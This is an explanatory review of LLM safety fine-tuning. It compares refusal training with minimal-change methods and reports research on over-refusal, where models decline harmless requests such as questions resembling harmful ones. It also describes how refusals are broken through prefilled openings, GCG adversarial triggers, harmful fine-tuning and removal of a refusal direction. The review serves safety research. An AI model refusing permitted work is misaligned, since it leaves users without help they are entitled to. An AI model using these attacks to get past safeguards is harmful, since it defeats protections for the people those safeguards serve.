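# Minimal-change safety fine-tuning compared with training models to refuse

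## How safety fine-tuning changes a model's answer

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which developers teach a large language model how to handle requests that could lead to harm. They usually use refusal rewriting, in which they write a refusal for each harmful request and train the model to give it instead of the answer it would otherwise have written. A smaller group of methods, called minimal-change training, uses training targets that keep most of the tokens of the model's own answer. Some of these methods insert a single warning token, some mark or retract the answer with a special token, and some change only the harmful passage.

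Minimal-change fine-tuning and refusal training both start from a model that can already write the harmful text. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model its abilities, instruction fine-tuning teaches it to follow requests, and safety fine-tuning teaches it to prioritize people's preferences about safe output. After the second stage, a model will attempt almost any instruction. The third stage has to change that while preserving the abilities from the first two, and the two approaches differ in how much of the answer they change to do so.

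### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Changing an early token therefore changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.

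In supervised fine-tuning, the developer provides requests paired with target answers and adjusts the model's weights until the target tokens become more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the target token at position t, and π is the probability that the model gives that token. With natural logarithms, a target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the target tokens that the model was least likely to write have the most effect on training.

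Preference training uses comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used people's judgements to train a reward model that scores answers, then applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers would score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) dropped the reinforcement learning and fitted the model to the preferences with a cross-entropy loss.

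The 2022 work also added a penalty, at every token, for drifting away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy that serves as such a yardstick is a reference model, and the usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of P and Q affects what is penalised. Lambert points out that when P is the trained model and Q is the reference model, the penalty is large wherever the trained model gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. When the order is reversed, the penalty is for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

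*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, used repeatedly in this literature, for fine-tuning a model without changing its original weights. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains only two much narrower matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly, so a developer can add, remove or swap the change at will. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, store safety training in such a LoRA module.

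### One letter, three training targets

Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten a neighbour into cutting down a hedge, and the model writes a 200-token letter. That letter is the harmful continuation. To change this behaviour, a developer could train the model on any of three targets.

One developer uses refusal rewriting, which trains the model on a 30-token reply that declines to write threats and perhaps offers a polite letter instead. A second developer keeps all 200 tokens of the original answer and inserts one red flag token, a special vocabulary item that the model learns to produce when its output is harmful or about to become so. A third keeps the greeting, the complaint about the hedge and the closing, but replaces the dozen threatening tokens with a dozen that propose mediation through the council.

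| Training target | Tokens removed | Tokens added | Total edits | Original tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-token refusal | 200 | 30 | 230 | 0 of 200 |
| Same letter plus one flag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 200 of 200 |
| Same letter, a dozen tokens replaced | 12 | 12 | 24 | 188 of 200 |

The target with the fewest edits is the one that still contains the threat, so its flag protects the neighbour only if the provider's software detects it and withholds the letter. The reworded letter is harmless as it stands, but only because the harm in this case was confined to a few phrases. If the user had asked for something harmful throughout, no edit of a dozen tokens would have made it safe.

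### Few edits and little movement

The table counts edits to the text. A change can also be small in the sense that the trained model's probabilities stay close to the reference model's, as measured by KL divergence. The two senses often go together and are easy to confuse, but a few invented numbers show that a change can be small in one sense and large in the other.

For example, the reference model might give the inserted flag a probability of one in a million at one position, because it was not trained to write it. If training raises that probability to 0.9 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1 in their old proportions, the divergence at that position is about 12.1, with the trained model first in the formula.

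In a paraphrase example, the reference model gives two synonyms probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at each of 200 positions, and training reverses the two figures. Under greedy decoding, every token of the answer changes because the second synonym is now the more likely one at every position. Yet the divergence is only about 0.02 per position, or 4.0 over the whole answer if the choices are independent of one another. That is a third of the divergence caused by the single inserted token.

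The order of the two models also matters here. With the reference model first, the flag contributes only about 2.3 and the paraphrase still contributes 4.0, so the ranking of the totals reverses, although the flag still contributes more per position. Published work uses both orders, so a KL figure should be reported with its direction. It should also be reported with the positions it covers, because a flag can change the model sharply at one point and barely change it in the rest of the answer or on harmless requests, as its designers intend. How far the refusal target moves a model can't be determined from the count of 230 edits, because it depends on how likely a refusal already was under the reference model.

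Minimal change in either sense is different from a small change to the weights. Jain and colleagues found that three common kinds of safety fine-tuning change models' behaviour on unsafe requests while altering certain weight matrices only minimally. A 35-megabyte LoRA module can likewise change every answer a model gives.

Some evidence suggests that the further fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities, the more the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, then measured how much performance the models had lost on unrelated tasks. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task. A quadratic curve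 in the KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

Supervised fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But in the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose, from all the fully correct sets of labels, the set closest to what the original model already produced, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of target matters more than the training algorithm, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build safety targets from the model's own words.

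The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. Among its supervised variants, a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Neither study trained models for safety. Low divergence is a reason to expect that a safety method will preserve a model's abilities, but benchmarks are still needed to check this.

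### What the attacker can reach

How well a safety method holds up depends on the attacker's access to the model, and published results can be interpreted only if that access is stated. An attacker with text-only access, often called black-box access, sends messages to a service and gets text back. The provider sees everything in between, including the probability of each token, and can remove special tokens or withhold an answer.

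Gray-box access may also let an attacker prefill the answer, which means fixing its first words so that the model continues from them, or choose the sampling settings and repeat a request until the model gives a bad answer. Some services also reveal the probabilities of ordinary tokens.

White-box access means having the model's weights. The attacker can then change the model's internal states directly or retrain it, and no provider stands between the model and its output. Xhonneux and colleagues do not claim protection in this setting, because someone who has the weights can read the harmful text whether or not it is flagged. Services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model fall between the second and third levels, because the customer can alter the model's behaviour but the provider keeps the weights and can still act on them afterwards.

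### Measures and test sets

The most common measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour y and N attack prompts x₁ … x_N as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to a prompt and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The definition is simple, but the details of measurement can swamp it. Earlier work often searched answers for set phrases, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model was allowed to generate could by itself change the resulting rate by up to 30 per cent. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and checked candidate classifiers on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies anyway. Comparisons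 between papers with different set-ups deserve little trust.

Work on red flag tokens instead reports a defence success rate, which is the share of attacked requests that end in a refusal or a raised flag. Xhonneux and colleagues count a flag as raised once its probability passes a threshold, which they set at 0.01 for one of their three models and 0.001 for the other two, so the token need not appear in the text. The defence and attack success rates need not add up to 100%. If the model writes the threatening letter in full and raises a flag, the defence counts as successful, but a classifier that reads only the letter would record a successful attack. An incoherent reply with no flag counts as neither a successful defence nor a successful attack.

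Safety fine-tuning can also lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For a method that flags answers, false alarms should count as over-refusals too, because a user whose provider withholds flagged answers experiences each one as a refusal. Researchers test general ability separately, usually with benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. A model can keep its scores on both while becoming more likely to refuse ordinary requests in conversation, so a steady MMLU score is little evidence of whether over-refusal has changed.

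Two test sets come up repeatedly. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, which its designers wrote with the usage policies of several AI companies as a guide:

- 200 standard behaviours, each a self-contained request;
- 100 that ask for copyrighted text;
- 100 that come with a passage of context, such as a profile of the person to deceive;
- 110 that come with an image.

The behaviours fall into seven subject categories, from cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons to harassment and misinformation. The designers set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and asked that nobody tune an attack or a defence on the test set. Their first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. They also introduced a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs or internal states that someone has altered to make it misbehave.

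*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Examples include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Human annotators labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, meaning any mixture of the two.

The 2023 results are old, but they show how often models could refuse safe questions. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. Without that prompt, the figures were 14 and 15.6 per cent. GPT-4's were 6.4 and 2 per cent. Röttger and colleagues thought the models refused because they were oversensitive to particular words.

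XSTest also includes 200 unsafe questions, most of them close copies of the safe ones with a few words changed. They are meant to catch a model that complies with everything, which would otherwise get a perfect score. XSTest does not present them as a full test of safety.

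## Training a model to refuse, and why the refusal is fragile

Refusal rewriting starts with a list of harmful requests and a refusal for each. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), Yuan and colleagues took 3,000 harmful instructions from a public dataset and had GPT-3.5-turbo write the safe answers. They mixed these with 60,000 examples of helpful answers, so safety examples made up less than 5 per cent of the training data.

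Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss on the refusal, given the harmful request x. The harmful continuation does not appear in that loss, so the training data contains no example of what the model should do when it is halfway through writing a threatening letter.

The harmless data are there to preserve the model's abilities and keep it from refusing everything. Developers often give the two parts fixed weights:

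L = α · L_refusal + (1 − α) · L_harmless

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) both set α to 0.2. Qi and colleagues also had the original model write the answers to the harmless requests, so the training target for those requests was the model's own wording.

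The preference-training version needs a harmful answer h as well as a refusal r for each request. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reduces

L_DPO = − log σ(β · m), where m = log [π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x)] − log [π(h|x) / π_ref(h|x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The margin m grows when the refusal gains probability relative to the reference model, but also when the harmful answer loses probability, which Zhao and colleagues see as a flaw for safety training. Each update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(βm)), which is 0.5 at the start. With their β of 0.5, this factor is below 0.01 once the margin reaches 10. Making a single token of the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely produces a margin that large, and later updates then barely raise the refusal's probability. In their experiments, DPO left refusal tokens less likely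 after a harmful opening than in the original model.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals tend to open the same way. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, and 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the model's safety depended on those openings, they took base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, and began their answers with the first words of a refusal. GPT-4 judged whether the completed answers were harmful.

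| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

A base model can continue a refusal once it has begun, because its training data contains enough examples. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model likely to begin with a refusal, without changing the rest of its behaviour.

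To see whether real chat models had been trained into this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. At each position in those answers, they computed the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model, D_KL(chat ‖ base). For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, where the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. They call this shallow safety alignment. The chat models had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't measure safety training alone, but that makes the small divergence at later positions more striking.

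Qi and colleagues think the training data partly explain why refusals are fragile. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that comes from the training loss. After "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training on those tokens does little to change its weights. They prove that if the later tokens have probabilities close to 1, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient at the start of training, whether the loss is supervised or DPO. This condition holds only loosely in practice.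 In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the gradient on a target token's score is still half its maximum. The proof is therefore better evidence that learning weakens after the opening than that it stops.

### When the opening is fixed or forgotten

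Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model opens the threatening letter with "Dear neighbour" to one in a thousand, but the model still has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the threat once it has written those words. In ordinary testing, the model will produce a harmful letter this way 0.09 per cent of the time. If an attacker prefills "Dear neighbour", the rate rises to 90 per cent, because the safety training only made the model less likely to write those two words.

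Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions without an attack. When they started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1 per cent. The rate rose to 51.5 per cent with ten tokens and 57.0 per cent with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

Attacks that don't set the opening themselves can exploit the same weakness. One is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of tokens that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added to a request. It succeeded on 36.5 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests and 65.6 per cent of those in AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions. Another attack, varying the sampling settings, produced harmful answers to 54.9 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests, because an unusual sample can by chance start without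 a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern by looking at where refusals begin. Across 800 attacked requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

These models are now old, but *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that the latest open-weight models it tested were also susceptible to prefilling, and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

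Further fine-tuning can remove the refusal opening without prefilling. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The chat model gave very low probabilities to the first tokens of those answers, so the loss was highest on those tokens and the model's predictions changed most there. Its predictions of later tokens needed much less retraining because safety training had barely changed them.

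### Teaching the refusal at later positions

The most direct repair keeps the refusal as the target but puts part of a harmful answer in front of it. Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, with the loss

L_recovery = − log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k)

In half of the cases, k is zero, which gives ordinary refusal training. In the rest, it is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model isn't trained to write them. In the hedge example, the letter would break off mid-threat and an apology would follow. A person would be unlikely to write that as an example of a good answer.

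They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such sets, each with a request, a harmful answer and a refusal, together with the harmless data. The attack success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent with forty. GCG still worked on 18.4 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests, about half as many as before. The scores on MMLU and on grade-school mathematics barely changed, while the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

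Yuan and colleagues start from the same idea in their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, and add a second component. In the first component, a harmful opening of random length precedes the full refusal, much as in the recovery examples. The second covers every position of the harmful answer:

L_transition = − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

At every position in the harmful answer, the model is trained to predict "sorry" as the next token. A 200-token letter therefore gives it 200 places to learn to switch to a refusal, while a recovery example gives it one. The harmful tokens are again only context.

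The ablation on Llama 3 70B suggests that this second component accounts for most of the effect. The figures are average attack success rates in per cent. One of the two white-box attacks was search-based, and the other removed the chat formatting so that the model continued the text.

| Training | Four black-box attacks | Two white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 63.6 | 84.5 |
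| Harmful openings before the refusal | 55.8 | 30.5 |
| "Sorry" at every position | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Both components | 11.8 | 3.0 |

Training with harmful openings alone helped a lot against the white-box attacks but much less against the black-box ones. One black-box attack hides the request in a programming task, so the harm becomes apparent only as the model writes the code. It succeeded 86.0 per cent of the time after standard training and 88.0 per cent with harmful openings added. Training on "sorry" at every position cut its success rate to 28.0 per cent. Resistance to prefilling is therefore weak evidence that a model will stop when harm emerges in another way.

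With both components, the average over all six attacks fell from 70.6 to 8.8 per cent, and the average helpfulness score went from 81.9 to 81.4. When Yuan and colleagues applied the method to the official instruction-tuned version of the same model, that attack average fell from 34.9 to 2.2 per cent, but helpfulness dropped by about two points. The method also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8 to 64.0 per cent until they added 200 borderline questions to the training data.

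Zhao and colleagues combine recovery training with a separate term that makes the harmful answer less likely. Their dual-objective loss is

L_dual = − log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − (2/β) log σ(− β log [π(h|x) / π_ref(h|x)])

Splitting the two aims fixes the problem they found in DPO. The push towards the refusal no longer fades just because the harmful answer has become unlikely. The push against the harmful answer still weakens as that answer becomes less likely, which avoids the unlimited pressure that can damage a model.

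A further version gives each refusal token its own weight:

wₜ = [π*(rₜ) / π_ref(rₜ)]^(1/τ)

Here π* is a model that already behaves more safely, in practice one trained with DPO. Both probabilities depend on the text so far. With τ = 5, as in the main experiments, a token that is 32 times likelier under the safer model counts twice as much as one that is equally likely under both. The weighting tends to emphasise words such as "cannot" that turn an answer towards refusal, though Zhao and colleagues report some noise in the weights.

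They compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. All figures in the table are percentages. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion. AutoDAN searches for fluent attack prompts, and the multi-turn attack gradually leads a conversation from a harmless subject to a harmful one.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
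|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| Dual-objective | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| Dual-objective with token weights | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 |

The recovery examples account for most of the improvement against prefilling, and the extra terms add a smaller gain. Even the best method fails on nearly half of the multi-turn attacks, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because the refusal training contained no long conversations. The token weights raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 40.9 to 44.0 per cent. The method also needs two extra models, one fine-tuned to write harmful answers and one trained with DPO to supply the weights.

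The most robust of these models had also changed most from its starting model. On malicious requests, recovery training produced a larger KL divergence than DPO and spread it more evenly over later positions. The version with token weights produced the largest divergence. HellaSwag scores barely fell, probably because the harmless data limited changes elsewhere. But if the model is still trained to refuse, making the refusal robust seems to require changing its behaviour on harmful requests more than standard training does.

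More recent work has continued to extend the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log-probability rose from 3.3 under the baseline to 9.0 under its staged training. A typical token therefore became about 8,000 times less likely, rather than 27 times.

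Improvements don't always carry over between models, though. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method designed against attacks in the prompt. The method also cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent. But on Llama3-8B, prefilling still succeeded between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent of the time, and the paper concludes that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefilling.

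Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone is the wrong goal. They found that a short harmful passage could make a model comply again even after a long refusal. Recovery examples teach a model to switch from harmful text to refusal, but they don't cover a refusal that later turns harmful. Yuan and colleagues did test one such case, an opening that refuses and then offers to answer anyway, and their model stayed safe on every request. Lyu and colleagues propose training the model to recover from harmful text wherever it appears in the answer.

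*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The divergence between the model with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The safety decision still comes early, but it no longer depends on the first few words of a refusal.

### Supervised and preference-trained models under attack

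In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared models given preference training for safety with models given only supervised fine-tuning. They attacked both with adversarial triggers, which are often nonsensical strings of tokens that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to a request. They measured how many percentage points each trigger added to the attack success rate on 25 harmful requests.

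The supervised models often looked safe without a trigger. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, a Llama 2 base model, on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models did. But after 100 steps of the search, triggers had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the supervised models in this test, and had not raised it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, which were both preference-trained. So a model can learn to reproduce another model's refusals without acquiring its resistance to attack. Triggers found on the supervised models also worked on harmful requests that were not used in the search.

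The best-controlled comparison doesn't support the conclusion that preference training makes refusals robust. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO, and the DPO version gave way as quickly as the supervised one. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well. The larger preference-trained models held up better than the supervised ones, but they also differed in other ways that could explain the gap. For example, several had gone through extensive testing by people trying to make them misbehave.

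The preference-trained models were also robust only under particular conditions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of these models, failed on 42.1 per cent of requests when Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens. They also had much more success attacking it with GCG, though they used a different set-up and judge.

### A single direction inside the model

The fragility is also visible in a model's internal states. At each layer, a model represents text as lists of numbers called activations, and a feature of the text can correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one such direction for refusal in each of the chat models they studied. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the activations, and refused harmless ones when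 they added it.

This attack requires access to the model's weights, but the attacker doesn't need to choose the answer's opening or retrain the model. Training the model to refuse later in an answer may not help against it, since a late refusal could depend on the same direction as an early one.

A later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to different directions in the model's activations rather than a single one. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. But pushing the activations along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Refusals may therefore share a common mechanism even though they differ in style and subject.

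*Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If that holds generally, a model that fails to refuse may still have detected the harm, and training could use that detection in some other way.

### Protecting the refusal during later fine-tuning

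Recovery examples don't stop a customer from fine-tuning the refusal away. Since that damage is greatest in the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that restrains changes there and leaves later tokens freer to adapt. At each position, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ [log π_aligned(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)])

where π_aligned is the model before the customer's fine-tuning, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more likely than it was originally. How fast it shrinks depends on βₜ, which they set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 20 times likelier, its weight is about 0.005 in positions two to five but still about 0.85 later in the answer.

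With this constraint, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent under standard fine-tuning. For a second attack, which trained the model to identify itself as an absolutely obedient agent, the rates were 8.1 and 79.5 per cent. The constraint mostly did little harm to useful fine-tuning. Scores for summarising conversations and writing database queries stayed within two points of standard fine-tuning, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7. On Gemma, the constraint did not reduce the mathematics score.

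In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to protect by vocabulary item instead of by position. They run a safety-trained model and its base model over refusals to harmful requests and find the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most. For Qwen2.5-7B, these "safety tokens" include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but".

As a test, they altered the probabilities of those 50 tokens in the base model while it answered harmful requests. Raising these probabilities cut the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Completely blocking the safety tokens increased the rate only to 41.5 per cent. Boosting the safety tokens is evidently a powerful way to produce refusals, but the model can often give a safe answer without them.

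During a customer's fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty, KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), on the safety tokens alone. When the customer's data are harmful, the original model can be a poor standard to preserve, because the harmful answer up to each position is part of its input and can lower its probability of refusing. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions that the original model makes without seeing the user's request. They give these predictions more weight when the fine-tuned model seems uncertain which safety token to use, and less later in the answer.

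They tested the method on 5,000 training examples, 500 of them harmful. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such a mixture to classify news articles, attacks succeeded on 95.0 per cent of HarmBench requests with standard fine-tuning, 45.5 per cent with Qi and colleagues' constraint and 13.5 per cent with the new method. In the mathematics task, the figures were 94.5, 80.0 and 29.5 per cent. Qi and colleagues' constraint also prevented the model from learning the mathematics task, where its accuracy was 55.95 per cent, compared with 80.89 per cent with the new method. Their constraint may do less well in these tests partly because its settings were chosen for other models and data.

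Despite the paper's title, restricting the KL penalty to a small number of tokens accounts for little of the gain in safety. In the news task, applying the penalty to the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0 per cent on HarmBench. Restricting it to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0, and giving more weight to the most important of those tokens lowered it to 51.5. Adding the predictions made without the user's request lowered the rate to 10.5. The last adjustment, which weakens those predictions later in the answer, raised the rate to 13.5 but recovered a little accuracy on the task.

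A provider could also try the simpler remedy of adding safe examples to the customer's data. Wang and colleagues added 500, to match the 500 harmful ones, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the news task. Attacks still succeeded on 84.5 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 1.0 per cent under their method. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the gap was much smaller, at 15.65 against 2.56 per cent. Accuracy on the news task was slightly higher with the safe examples than with their method, at 90.8 against 87.8 per cent. These results come from one model and one task, and a larger or better-matched set of safe examples might do better.

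On the same model and task, the new method took 1.6 times as long as standard fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory. It protects the model only when the provider controls the fine-tuning.

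## What refusal training costs in helpfulness

Methods that make refusals more robust often make a model refuse more harmless requests too, as Yuan and colleagues found before they added borderline questions to their training data. Refusal training can also reduce a model's ability to reason or recall facts.

### How harmless wording comes to trigger a refusal

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model is trained to refuse the whole request, and a single example doesn't show which words made it harmful. The model can therefore learn to link refusal with "can you help me" or "create a video" as well as with fakery. Xue and colleagues call harmless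 cues like these "refusal triggers".

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests and keep everything else. A request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request three times, making each version less similar to the original than the last. The least similar versions included questions such as how to obtain documents safely from an office.

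They gave ordinary refusal training to Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with a variant of refusal training that puts a short agreeable opening before the refusal. In the runs below, they mixed in ordinary harmless examples, with α again set to 0.2. The figures are refusal rates in per cent.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
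|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals became less common with distance from the training data, but Llama 3 still refused nearly half of the most distant requests. Llama 2 showed part of this pattern before the training, which raised its refusal rate by about 45 percentage points for the closest requests and 29 for the most distant. When the training data contained no harmless examples, Llama 3 refused at least 96 per cent of the requests at every distance.

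The models' internal states are consistent with this explanation. Xue and colleagues compared activations for ordinary user requests with those for refusal triggers, and found that requests Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than requests it answered did.

### The stock refusal sentence

Repetitive answers may strengthen these links. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variety of neighbouring token pairs is about 0.048 in safety data and 0.205 in general instruction data, and connects such repetition with over-refusal.

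In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the stock refusal sentence is what reduces helpfulness. They split each safety answer into a refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is dangerous or illegal about the request. They used a larger model to edit 256 safety examples into versions with the statement, the rationale or both, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. They then added the same 1,024 general examples to each version and fine-tuned four base models under identical settings.

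A model trained only on rationales doesn't say that it is refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, it answered that doing so is illegal and could kill people, and suggested professional help for problems with the home. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, whereas the model trained on both refusals and rationales apologised and declined.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The other two sets contain harmful requests. A judge model counted partial or overcautious answers to the harmless questions as failures to comply.

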